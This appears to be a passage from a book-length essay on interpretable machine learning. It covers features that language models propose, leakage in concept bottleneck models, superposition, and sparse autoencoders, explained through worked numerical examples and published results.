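People often object that hand-made features require different experts for each new subject. The cloud project combined statisticians with a meteorologist and instrument specialists, and none of its three features would help predict pneumonia. In fields such as image recognition, general methods that learn their own features have also tended to come to outperform hand-made ones as computers became faster. Something similar may be happening with clouds. A later neural network uses the raw brightness from all nine MISR cameras, and its developers report that it also beats the two older methods, though that doesn't show whether it beats the three features.

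Automatic methods sometimes find features that people can understand. Murdoch and colleagues describe a study that broke down images of gene activity in fruit fly embryos into 21 basic patterns, which biologists could recognise as regions that later become organs. But such methods find patterns whether or not people have concepts for them, and principal components usually don't match any such concept.

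Language models could make expertise easier to obtain, since their training covers text from almost every field. They can already propose features, either as a short program that calculates the feature or as a sentence that a language model judges true or false for each case.

### Features written as code

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MedFeat*, use a language model to add features to tables of patient data. Their system works as follows:

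1. It trains a prediction model on the raw features and ranks them by importance with SHAP.
2. It draws small groups of features at random, favouring the important ones.
3. It asks the language model to turn each group into new features, written as a short program. The prompt lists earlier successes and failures, and explains which patterns the prediction model can't easily learn by itself.
4. It retrains the prediction model with each proposal and tests it on other patients. It keeps the best proposal unless the score falls by more than 0.01.
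5. It repeats the process, by default for three rounds.

If the prediction model is a logistic regression, the prompt asks for nonlinear transformations, interactions between features and composite features. One result, for predicting whether a patient will leave hospital within a day, was age multiplied by length of stay. With this feature, the score includes

w₁·age + w₂·days + w₃·age·days

and each extra day changes it by w₂ + w₃·age. Suppose w₂ is 0.10 and w₃ is −0.002. An extra day then raises the score of a 30-year-old by 0.04 and lowers that of an 80-year-old by 0.06. Someone who read only the weight on days would think that a longer stay makes discharge more likely for everyone.

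The model is still a weighted sum, but the complexity has moved from its structure into its features. In the additive model for pneumonia, terms like this were part of the structure, and doctors read them from heat maps. Calling such a term a feature makes the model linear without making it easier to understand. A heat map of age and length of stay would be more useful to a doctor than the three separate weights.

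Zhang and colleagues tested the system on seven medical tasks. The table gives each model's average AUC after they tuned its settings, with boosted trees as the less readable alternative.

| Model | Raw features | With the new features |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.722 | 0.730 |
| Boosted trees | 0.748 | 0.753 |

The new features closed about 30% of the gap between logistic regression and boosted trees on raw data. Before tuning, logistic regression beat the boosted trees on average even without the new features, mostly because the default settings suited the trees poorly.

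The gain of 0.008 is also smaller than the 0.01 drop that the system tolerates when deciding whether to keep a feature. The tolerance allows for noise, but it also means a feature can stay in the model without improving it. Anyone who wants a short, readable model would have to remove such features afterwards. Some of the features do seem to capture real medical patterns. When the researchers added features developed on American intensive-care data to boosted trees for patients in Oxford, AUC rose in all five runs, by 0.004 to 0.047.

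*SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to DNA and keeps only ten features per model. In one test, the models predicted which stretches of mouse DNA would be the first to regain a gene-silencing chemical mark after a drug had removed it. The best ten-feature models had an AUC of 0.87, and one feature alone, the density of places where the letter C is followed by G, had an AUC of 0.84. The researchers report that their small models are competitive with a neural network trained on the same sequences.

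Biologists already knew that this feature mattered, so it might have come from the language model's training data. To check, Saveliev and colleagues ran the system again without giving the language model the name of the biological process. They also fitted a linear model to features that didn't come from a language model. Both checks identified the same feature. A geneticist can count the letter pairs in a sequence by hand and get the value that the model uses.

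### Features written as sentences

A program can't count its way to the meaning of a doctor's note, so some systems let a language model calculate the features as well. Suppose a hospital wants to predict from such notes which patients will be readmitted. A language model reads samples from patients who were and weren't readmitted, and proposes questions such as "does the note mention a fall?" It then answers every question for every note, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Finally, an ordinary logistic regression finds weights for the answers, for example

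score = −2 + 0.9·(mentions a fall) + 0.6·(lives alone) − 0.7·(walks unaided)

A patient who has fallen, lives alone and can't walk unaided scores −0.5, which corresponds to a 38% chance of readmission. Without the fall, the chance would be 20%.

A prompt has room for only a small sample of the texts, so the language model may miss patterns that appear only across thousands of them. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with HypotheSAEs, a method that finds the patterns first and then puts them into words. An existing network turns each text into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. A second, smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder, converts the embedding into learned features, then approximately reconstructs the embedding from them. Only a few features can be active at once (32 out of 1,024 for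 restaurant reviews), which tends to make each one correspond to a recognisable concept.

The learned features still have no names, because sparse autoencoders measure concepts without describing them in English (*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, 2025). Movva and colleagues first use a lasso to select the 20 features that best predict the outcome. For each feature, GPT-4o compares ten texts in which it is strongly active with ten in which it is weakly active, and writes a sentence that distinguishes them. GPT-4o does this three times, and a cheaper language model tests which sentence fits best. The cheaper model then judges whether each of the 20 chosen sentences is true of new texts, and a regression assigns weights to its answers.

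The researchers applied the method to clicks on news headlines, restaurant ratings and the party membership of speakers in the US Congress. Headlines that mentioned surprise or shock got more clicks, and those that included a question for the reader got fewer. Of the 60 sentences the method produced, 45 made a significant contribution on new texts, compared with 24 for the best of three other methods. The sentences explained 76% of the variation in restaurant ratings and had an AUC of about 0.7 on each of the other two tasks. For the congressional speeches, the whole process took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, far less than a team of experts would need.

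Those three rivals also produce features in words, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy readability costs. According to *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, some is lost on the way from the embedding to the 20 sentences. Movva and colleagues also proved a limit on how much the last step, from learned feature to sentence, can lose. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without a feature, for an outcome between 0 and 1. Then

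S(sentence) ≥ S(learned feature) − δ

where δ measures how badly the two match. Suppose the learned feature is active in 10% of texts and has an S of 0.4. If 80% of the texts that activate it fit the sentence, and 80% of those that fit the sentence activate it, then δ is 0.2/0.9, or 0.22. The sentence is certain to keep an S of only 0.18, less than half the original. If both figures are 60%, δ is 0.44 and the guarantee is worthless.

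Wording also matters in practice. For each of 20 learned features from restaurant reviews, the researchers compared the best and worst of ten candidate sentences. Together, the best sentences explained 76% of the variation in ratings, and the worst explained 61%. For one feature, the best sentence was about disputes over bills or refunds, and the worst was about restaurants trying to respond to a complaint. The worst sentence sounds just as plausible but has almost no relation to the ratings.

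### What a sentence adds when a network computes its value

In the final regression, however, the sentence defines the feature. The language model answers it as a question about each text, and the answer is the feature's value. A doctor can read a patient's note and check the answer. If the note reads "no history of falls" and the language model has recorded a fall, the doctor can change the 1 to a 0 and recalculate the score. Nobody can check and correct V14 in the card-fraud data, or an unlabelled neuron, in this way.

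Sentences can also carry more meaning than the features programs traditionally extract from text. An earlier study of Congress found that Democrats use the phrase "oil companies" more often, but the count alone doesn't show what they think of these companies. The corresponding sentence from HypotheSAEs is about criticising oil companies.

People still can't see why the language model answers yes or no, and its mistakes change what the weights mean. Suppose 10% of notes mention a fall, and the language model correctly marks 90% of these but also marks 5% of the other notes. A third of the notes it marks then don't mention a fall. If the true readmission rate is 40% after a fall and 20% otherwise, the rates for marked and unmarked notes are 33% and 20%. The readmission model would understate the difference by about a third. The hospital could discover this by having staff label a few hundred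 notes.

A subtler problem arises when the language model relies on parts of the text that are irrelevant to the question. If it tends to label positive reviews as mentioning friendly staff, whether or not they do, the weight on that feature partly measures general satisfaction. Concept bottleneck models, networks that first predict concepts labelled by people, can have the same problem.

In the extreme case, the language model makes the whole prediction when it computes a feature. One of the rival methods produced a feature for whether a restaurant review "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience". That feature alone explained 67% of the variation in ratings, but Movva and colleagues object that it practically restates the task. A linear model with this one feature is simple and easy to understand, but it doesn't show what makes customers unhappy. Features about food poisoning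 or rude staff are more informative because each covers only part of the judgement, and the regression has to combine them.

Whether the hidden part matters depends on the use. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are especially good for discovering unknown concepts, even if they may be less effective for acting on known ones. A researcher who discovers a surprising sentence can test it in a new study before anyone relies on it. But a hospital that scores patients every day would have to keep checking the language model's answers. If the provider replaces the language model with a new version, the feature values can change even though every sentence and weight stays the same.

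## Concept bottleneck models: when a feature's name and its content differ

A feature such as "mentions a fall" has a readable name, but its values depend on how a language model judges whether a text mentions one, so they may not match the name. Any variable can have this problem, because a model computes with the variable's values and doesn't use its name. The alignment researcher John Wentworth made this argument in a 2022 post, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*.

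### A diagram with random labels

Wentworth starts from a causal diagram in the style of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for work on the mathematics of cause and effect. The season affects how often it rains and how often people run the sprinkler. Either can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. With probabilities attached to the arrows, a program can reason from effects back to causes. Suppose, ignoring the season, that it rains on 30% of days, and that the pavement is wet on 90% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. If the pavement is wet, the chance that it rained is

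0.3·0.9 / (0.3·0.9 + 0.7·0.2) = 0.27/0.41 ≈ 66%

The program still gets 66% if "rain" is renamed "xqv7" and "wet" is renamed "bhd2". Wentworth points out that the same diagram could also describe sleep. The season affects bedroom temperature and how much someone exercises, both affect how well the person sleeps, and sleep affects the next day's work. If the labels were random strings, nobody could tell whether the diagram was about rain or sleep.

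Wentworth argues that interpretability means connecting the quantities inside a model to things outside it, and that a label doesn't make that connection. A node called "tree" therefore needs checking as much as an unnamed neuron that seems to respond to trees. Wentworth even suggests we may be lucky that neural networks are winning, because their unlabelled nodes at least don't give anyone false confidence.

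McDermott (1976) had made a similar complaint to programmers decades earlier in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, which criticised "wishful mnemonics", among other things. Ireson-Paine explains in an appreciation of the paper that these are names, like "theorem" or "understand", that describe what a programmer would like a piece of code to do rather than what it does. "Grey-level nonuniformity" in the tumour signature was arguably such a name.

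Several commenters on Wentworth's post agreed with the main point but thought the title went too far. One compared two models that solve the same problem, one with five unlabelled parameters and the other with 5,000, and said the smaller one is easier to understand. This seems right, because a person could work out what five anonymous variables stand for by comparing each with weather records, but couldn't do so for 5,000. The commenter added that if the models had a trillion and a quadrillion parameters, nobody would understand either.

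Another commenter said the difference comes from learning. A neural network would also be interpretable if somebody chose a meaning for every neuron and designed the weights to match, but deep learning doesn't work like that. This reply is strongest for inputs that people measure. A column labelled "rain" may contain mistakes, like the heart rates of zero in the pneumonia data, but if it comes from a rain gauge, training won't change what the gauge measures. A learned variable can come to respond to other things during training while keeping the same name.

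### Networks with named features inside

Concept bottleneck models are a good test of the argument because their learned features have names that people chose, and researchers have records of the true values. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named these models in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), although similar models for recognising faces and animals date back to 2009.

The model works in two steps. A network g turns an image x into one score per concept, such as "has black wings". A final model f then makes the prediction from these scores alone:

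prediction = f(g(x))

Koh and colleagues tried this on two tasks. The first was to identify a bird's species from a photograph, using 11,788 photographs, 200 species and 112 yes-or-no concepts. Here f was a linear model on named features, the kind of model people tend to call interpretable. The second task was to grade arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3. The ten concepts were signs that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and f was a small neural network.

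They compared three ways of training:

1. In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts from images, and f learns to predict the answer from the true concepts. The two meet only when the model is in use.
2. In sequential training, g learns first, in the same way. Then f learns from g's scores instead of the true concepts.
3. In joint training, both learn together by minimising the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts. The number λ sets how much the concepts matter. It was 0.01 for birds and 1 for knees.

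The knee errors in the table are root mean square errors, which give roughly the typical size of a mistake. They are measured in grades for the answer and in standard deviations for the concepts. The ordinary network has no concepts, so the researchers tried to recover them afterwards by fitting linear models to its internal values.

| Model | Wrong species | Wrong bird concepts | Knee grade error | Knee concept error |
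|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3% | 0.441 | 0.680 |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy for knees, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. For birds, the bottleneck reduced accuracy by two to seven percentage points. But when the researchers pasted the birds onto new backgrounds that no longer matched those in training, the bottleneck models misidentified the species 48% to 50% of the time, compared with 63% for the ordinary network.

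Concept bottleneck models are attractive mainly because a user can correct them. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, they can change the bone spur score, and f recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by filling in true values from the dataset. Correcting two concepts reduced the typical error in the knee grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3.

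Replacing the concept scores with their true values, however, made one version of the knee model's grades slightly less accurate. This version was trained jointly with λ at 0.01, which put little weight on predicting the concepts correctly. If each score meant only what its name suggests, the true values should have made the grades more accurate.

### What the concept labels recorded

Some of the names were inaccurate before training began. Radiologists assessed every participant's knees for narrowing of the joint, but they looked for the other signs only in people who had arthritis in at least one knee at some visit. The dataset has zeros for everyone else, so for eight of the ten concepts, a zero means either that a radiologist didn't find the sign or that no radiologist looked for it.

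The bird concept labels came from non-expert online workers, who often disagreed, for instance about whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half the photographs of a species had the label "black wings", they gave that label to all of them. This makes "black wings" mean something like "belongs to a species that usually has black wings". A brown-winged female of such a species is labelled as black-winged, and a network that recognises the species from its beak can predict the label correctly without using the wings.

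This may help to explain a result in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021). Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues used standard methods to highlight the parts of an image that most affect a score. For "wing pattern", the highlights covered the whole bird, even in the independently trained model. The researchers caution that these methods may not suit concept bottleneck models.

### How 0.91 and 0.97 can both mean yes

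Training can add a further mismatch called leakage, in which a concept's score carries information that its true value doesn't contain.

Take two invented species, A and B, which are equally common and both have red wings. The true value of "red wings" is yes for every bird, so a final model that knows only this can do no better than toss a coin. Now suppose that the network gives every A a score of 0.91 and every B a score of 0.97. Both scores mean yes, so the concept is right for every bird. But the final model can use

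score for B = 100·(red wings) − 94

which is −3 for an A and +3 for a B. In a logistic regression, these correspond to a 5% and a 95% chance of B, so the model identifies every bird correctly.

Someone who read the weight of 100 would conclude that red wings are strong evidence for B, although A has them too. Correcting the feature's value can also make the model's answer wrong. Suppose a birdwatcher looks at an A, sees that its wings are red and changes 0.91 to 1. The score rises to 6, and the model, which had correctly classified the bird as an A, now gives a 99.8% probability that it is a B.

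Joint training encourages such codes. The usual penalty for a prediction is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the truth. Giving the A's 0.91 instead of 0.97 raises the average penalty on the concept by only 0.03. Being able to tell the species apart lowers the average penalty on the answer from 0.69 to 0.05. The code therefore pays off unless λ is above about 20, and the bird model's λ was 0.01. (That model also passed on its scores before converting them to probabilities. On that scale 0.91 and 0.97 become 2.3 and 3.5, which are even easier to tell apart.)

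*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses information theory to describe leakage. A representation is sufficient if it keeps all the information about a concept, and minimal if it keeps nothing else. Training a score to match a concept helps make it sufficient but does little to make it minimal.

### Experiments that revealed leakage

Margeloiu and colleagues tested for leakage by training knee models with a single concept each. When the final model received the concept's true value, its error was between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept, which shows roughly how much one sign can reveal about the grade. Independently trained models had similar errors, between 0.58 and 0.79. Jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts, so most of the information they used can't have been about the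 concept. The researchers concluded that independent training may be the only kind that works as intended.

Leakage can also occur without joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) used images of handwritten digits with two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were false for every image. They first trained a network to score the concepts, without using the odd-or-even labels. Then they trained a second network to predict from the two scores alone whether a digit was odd or even. If the scores had reflected only the two concepts, the second network would have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

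The score for the concept "4" reflects how close an image comes to being a 4, not just whether it is one. A 9 probably looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so its score will be a little higher, which helps separate odd digits from even ones. Even meaningless concepts helped predict whether a digit was odd or even. The researchers randomly divided images of four digits into "true" and "false" many times and trained a network to predict these labels. As they added more labels, the scores came to predict odd and even almost as well as the pixels did.

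They also tested what happens when a concept is missing. In an artificial dataset, the answer was yes if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. Those two determine the answer when they agree, but when they disagree it depends on the third. Predictions based only on the true values of the two concepts can therefore be right at most 75% of the time. The jointly trained model was right more than 90% of the time because its two concept scores also contained information about the missing number.

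Adding a spare, unnamed feature for the missing concept didn't solve this. The spare feature didn't consistently match the missing concept, and sometimes it carried information about the other two. Forcing the features to be uncorrelated also failed, partly because uncorrelated features can still depend on each other.

Mahinpei and colleagues draw a practical lesson for doctors. If a model's "tremor" score predicts Parkinson's disease well, this doesn't establish that tremors do.

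### Repairs and what they cost

One fix is to round each score to yes or no before passing it to the final model. In the red-winged bird example, 0.91 and 0.97 would both become 1, and the code would disappear. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compares models that pass on yes-or-no values with models that pass on scores. Instead of rounding, its yes-or-no models average the final predictions over many random draws of yes and no. The training times below are approximate totals, calculated from the time per pass through the data and the number of passes.

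| What the final model receives | All 112 bird concepts right | Species right | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, joint training, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% | 0.9 hours |
| Scores, joint training, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% | 0.9 hours |
| Scores, independent training | 48.1% | 72.8% | 0.9 hours |
| Yes or no | 68.0% | 79.5% | 2.1 hours |
| Yes or no, predicted in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% | 4.6 hours |

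The joint model got every concept right in only 0.1% of photographs. Its mistakes are spread over almost every bird, as one would expect if training had adjusted the concept scores to encode the species. The average error rate alone doesn't explain this. Koh and colleagues' joint model got 3.1% of individual concepts wrong, or three or four per photograph, which could easily leave at least one mistake in nearly every photograph. But their sequential model made slightly more mistakes on average, and Havasi and colleagues' version of it still got every concept right in 46% of photographs.

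With λ at 0.1, the concepts are about as accurate as with independent training, so concept accuracy alone wouldn't reveal the problem. But when the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with their true values, the jointly trained models that pass on scores quickly got worse at naming the species, while the independent and yes-or-no models improved.

The plain yes-or-no model loses some accuracy because it predicts each concept separately, so it can't represent that an animal may have fur or scales but not both. Havasi and colleagues fixed this by predicting the concepts one after another, with each prediction taking the earlier ones into account. Their model's accuracy is within one percentage point of the most accurate leaky model's, but training took about five times as long. On a hospital task with simpler data, it took seven times as long.

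Rounding can't help when important concepts are missing. For such cases, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel, a set of unnamed yes-or-no features that training can use for whatever the named concepts leave out. With the side channel, the models matched the accuracy of leaky ones and users could still correct them. Part of each prediction then has no explanation in words, but the user can see how much the model relies on this part and can switch it off. The researchers measure the reliance with a completeness score,

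C = (information about the answer in the concepts) / (information about the answer in the concepts and the image together)

which is 1 if the concepts capture everything relevant.

Yes-or-no features don't fully prevent leakage either. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless ones revealed more about the digits than expected. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues keep the scores but compute them with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a network many times with randomly chosen neurons switched off. They report that the resulting scores don't leak.

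Concept embedding models, by contrast, represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of one, which makes them more accurate when concepts are missing. The list also leaves more room for information other than the concept, and *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* warns that these models may be less interpretable than plain concept bottleneck models.

### Measuring leakage

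Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't lower a model's accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts whether someone in a photograph is male, and whose score for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team. The paper proposes a measure that starts with the concepts least related to the answer and adds the others one by one. At each step, it compares how well the concepts' learned scores and their true values predict the answer. The measure is zero if the scores never predict the answer better than the true values do, and close to 1 if the scores leak heavily.

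Other measures use mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity tells you about another. For a concept with true value C and score Ĉ, and an answer Y, the leakage is

I(Ĉ; Y) − I(C; Y)

The two red-winged species can't be told apart from the true value but can be told apart perfectly from the score, so the leakage is one bit, the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. A similar formula measures how much more information two scores give about each other than the true concepts do. These amounts have to be estimated from data, usually by training a separate classifier. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, tested this mainly on synthetic data and found that the choice of classifier affects how stable the estimate is, with boosted trees the most reliable.

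A low leakage value can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated both kinds of leakage for four designs, with only one training run each. Leakage about the answer was 0.05 for a plain bottleneck model, 0.10 for a concept embedding model, and 0.11 for a model that represents each concept by a probability distribution. It was 0.002 for the fourth design, but only because that design predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concept scores didn't have to carry extra information about the answer.

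All these measures compare scores with true values, which newer models often lack. According to *CHOQOLATE* (2026), researchers can now use networks trained on both images and text, mostly one called CLIP, to build bottleneck models without labelling concepts by hand. But somebody still has to label a sample of images to check whether the score named "black wings" measures black wings.

### Whether leakage is always bad

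Most researchers treat leakage as a fault to remove, but Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some of it is necessary because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. An independently trained model with only 22 of the bird concepts identified 47.6% of birds, while a model with the same 22 concepts and 500 unnamed features identified 73.3%.

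Earlier models of this mixed kind often ignored users' corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga prevents this by adding a training penalty for any error that remains in the answer after true values replace all the named scores. The final model then has to use the named concepts, and the unnamed features supply what is missing. The mixed model predicted its concepts about as well as the independent one (AUC 0.937 against 0.939), and corrections improved its answers.

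Both final models are linear, so Espinosa Zarlenga also compared their weights. For each species, the mixed and independent models shared an average of 4.3 of the five concepts with the largest weights. Two independent models from different training runs shared 4.5, while a mixed model without the penalty shared only 2.0 with the independent one. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why anyone who calls the independent model interpretable would not say the same of the mixed one.

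One answer is that five large weights don't account for the prediction. The mixed model is about 26 percentage points more accurate, and the gain has to come from information outside the 22 concepts, spread over features that nobody can name. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanation is partial but still considers it useful. That seems fair for a user who wants to correct the model, but less so for an auditor who needs to know everything a decision was based on.

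Successful corrections are also weaker evidence about meaning than they appear. In another experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga picked 22 neurons in an otherwise ordinary network and trained the network with the new penalty, but never trained the neurons to predict the concepts. Corrections still improved the network's answers, although the neurons matched their concepts with an AUC of only 0.81. A network can learn how to respond when a user sets a neuron to "black wings" even if that neuron doesn't detect black wings well.

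Where the extra information is kept also matters. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) says that leakage about the answer can be useful if it is well controlled, but that leakage between concepts is always undesirable. A mixed model can keep the extra information in unnamed features, where nobody will mistake it for wing colour. A birdwatcher can then correct the wing colour and see the effect, but when two species share all 22 concepts, the named features can't explain how the model tells them apart.

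## Language models: readable inputs and unreadable internal features

People choose and name the concepts in a concept bottleneck model before training, whereas a language model's features form during training and have no names. The language model's input is text that anyone who knows the language can read, but the model computes with these features rather than with words.

A language model predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It replaces each token with a list of numbers, called activations, which each layer then revises, drawing on the lists of earlier tokens. Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, has 26 layers and 2,304 activations per token. The last step computes a weighted sum for each possible next token, so a language model, like other networks, ends in a linear model. After "The secretaries near the cars", a good model gives "have" a higher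 probability than "has". The activations must therefore contain the information that the subject is plural, but none of them is labeled "plural".

Readable input is still useful because anyone can replace "secretaries" with "secretary" and see how the prediction changes. But nobody can try enough inputs to learn what a model does in general. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different texts of just ten tokens.

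### A program without variable names

Programmers can understand a program without trying every input because they can read its code. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah (2022) hopes that researchers can understand a neural network by reading its weights in the same way. The paper compares a trained network to a compiled program, with the weights as the instructions and the activations as the memory. A compiler translates a programmer's code into binary instructions and normally drops variable names such as "age". Someone who has only the compiled program sees instructions that act on memory locations.

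The instruction y = x + 5 is easy to follow, but it means nothing to a reader who doesn't know what x and y are. Someone reverse engineering a compiled program therefore has to work out how its memory divides into variables and what each variable represents. Similarly, a weight that connects two activations means nothing to a reader who doesn't know what the activations represent.

Dividing a computer's memory into parts is often easy because most bytes hold one thing. Networks sometimes have a similar arrangement. Functions like ReLU act on each neuron separately, which makes training more likely to give each neuron its own feature. This may be why neurons in image networks match human concepts better than random mixtures of neurons do. The lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer in a language model have no natural axes. A researcher could rotate them, as u and v rotate a and b in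 the loan example, and undo the rotation in the next set of weights without changing any prediction.

Even where neurons have a special status, many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that neurons that respond to one clear feature seem to be rare in large language models.

### Three features in two dimensions

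Elhage and colleagues propose an explanation called superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Each feature is a direction in the space of activations, and the directions overlap a little.

Suppose a layer has only two activations but needs to record three features of a text: whether it is in French, whether it uses legal language, and whether it contains DNA sequences. The network can give them three directions at equal angles:

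- French: (1, 0)
- Legal: (−0.5, 0.87)
- DNA: (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores a text by adding up the directions of the text's active features. It reads a feature back by multiplying each of the two stored numbers by the matching number in that feature's direction, adding the results, and using a ReLU to turn a negative total into zero.

| Active features | Stored activations | French read back | Legal read back | DNA read back |
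|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Legal | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| DNA | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| French and legal | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is active, the network recovers it perfectly. But someone who watched only the first activation would see −0.5 for both English contracts and DNA sequences. Rotating the axes could fix this problem for u and v, but it can't here because there are three features and only two axes.

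Representing the extra feature causes errors when several features are active together. The network recovers both features of a French contract at only half strength, and it represents a text with all three features the same way as a text with none. How much this matters depends on how often it happens. If each feature is active in 1% of texts, independently of the others, only about 3 texts in 10,000 have two or more active features. If each is active in half of all texts, half of all texts have two or more.

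Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five artificial features in two dimensions and found that the networks stored more features when each was active less often. When the features were active most of the time, the networks stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

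Larger layers have room for far more features, because the number of directions nearly at right angles to one another can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) says that there are typically far more features than neurons, but far fewer active features than neurons. Elhage and colleagues showed this in small artificial networks, but they say it is very unclear how much of what they found carries over to real ones.

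### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition is the problem, a possible remedy is to find the directions and rewrite the activations in terms of them. Sparse autoencoders, which Movva and colleagues used to find patterns in restaurant reviews, are the best-known tool for this. Researchers apply them to the inside of a language model as follows:

1. They run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activations x at one point in the network.
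2. An encoder turns x into a longer list of feature values, f = ReLU(Wx + b), where training sets W and b. For the 2,304 activations of Gemma-2-2B, the list might have 73,728 features.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild x from the features. Each feature has a direction d of length 1, and the reconstruction is x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c, where c is another learned list of constants.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make this loss as small as possible, on average over all the recorded activations:

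L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

5. People, or another language model, read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and write a description of it.

The first term of the loss is the squared distance between the activations and their reconstruction. The second term penalizes active features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This works like the lasso penalty, but it applies to feature values instead of weights. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the k features with the largest values for each token.

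The toy example shows why the penalty can help. An autoencoder could rebuild every activation in the table from four directions along the axes: right, up, left and down. Rebuilding the legal text's activation would take 0.5 of "left" and 0.87 of "up", for a penalty of 1.37λ. With the three true directions, it takes one feature with a value of 1, for a penalty of λ. The penalty therefore favours the true directions, as long as only one or a few features are usually active at a time.

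An autoencoder leaves the language model and its structure unchanged. It is a change of variables, like the one from a and b to u and v, but here researchers hope the new variables will be the readable ones. They don't specify which concepts it should find. Early autoencoders found features for DNA sequences and legal terms, among others, and researchers later scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

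### Nurses, professors and gender

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) give the clearest example of a benefit from this change of variables. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, to tell from a short biography whether someone was a nurse or a professor. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could do equally well by learning gender. They then tested it on equal numbers of male and female nurses and professors.

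The original classifier got 61.9% of professions right. If "nurse" counts as a guess that the person is a woman, its answers matched gender 87.4% of the time. These figures imply that it correctly classified about 99% of male professors and female nurses but only about 24% of female professors and male nurses. The classifier was linear and its input was readable text, but its weights applied to activations that nobody could interpret, so reading the weights would not have revealed its reliance on gender.

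Marks and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders at many points in the network. They estimated how much each feature affected the classifier's answers, then read text that activated the 67 most influential ones. They judged 55 of these irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted language associated with women, and set those 55 to zero inside the network. In another version, they also retrained the classifier afterwards on the same one-sided biographies.

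| Classifier | Correct profession | Answer matches gender | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 readable features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Same features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The repaired classifier was about as accurate as one trained on balanced data. The researchers had planned to repeat the exercise with neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Instead, they chose the neurons in the table with the help of the balanced data, which should have been an advantage. Using the balanced data to choose 55 features gave 88.5% accuracy, the same as choosing them by interpreting them.

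The repair is similar to editing the asthma term in the pneumonia model. The answers matched gender slightly less often after retraining than before it, even though retraining could have let correlated features take over the effect of the removed ones.

### Deleting "she" works too

The example is less impressive than it first appears. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a post named after the repair method, describes a much simpler fix. Its author deleted pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies and trained a linear classifier on what was left. Its accuracy was 93.7% overall and 89.2% for the worst group, essentially the same as the repaired classifier's. (This used an earlier layer of the network. With the layer that Marks and colleagues used, overall accuracy was 86.5%.)

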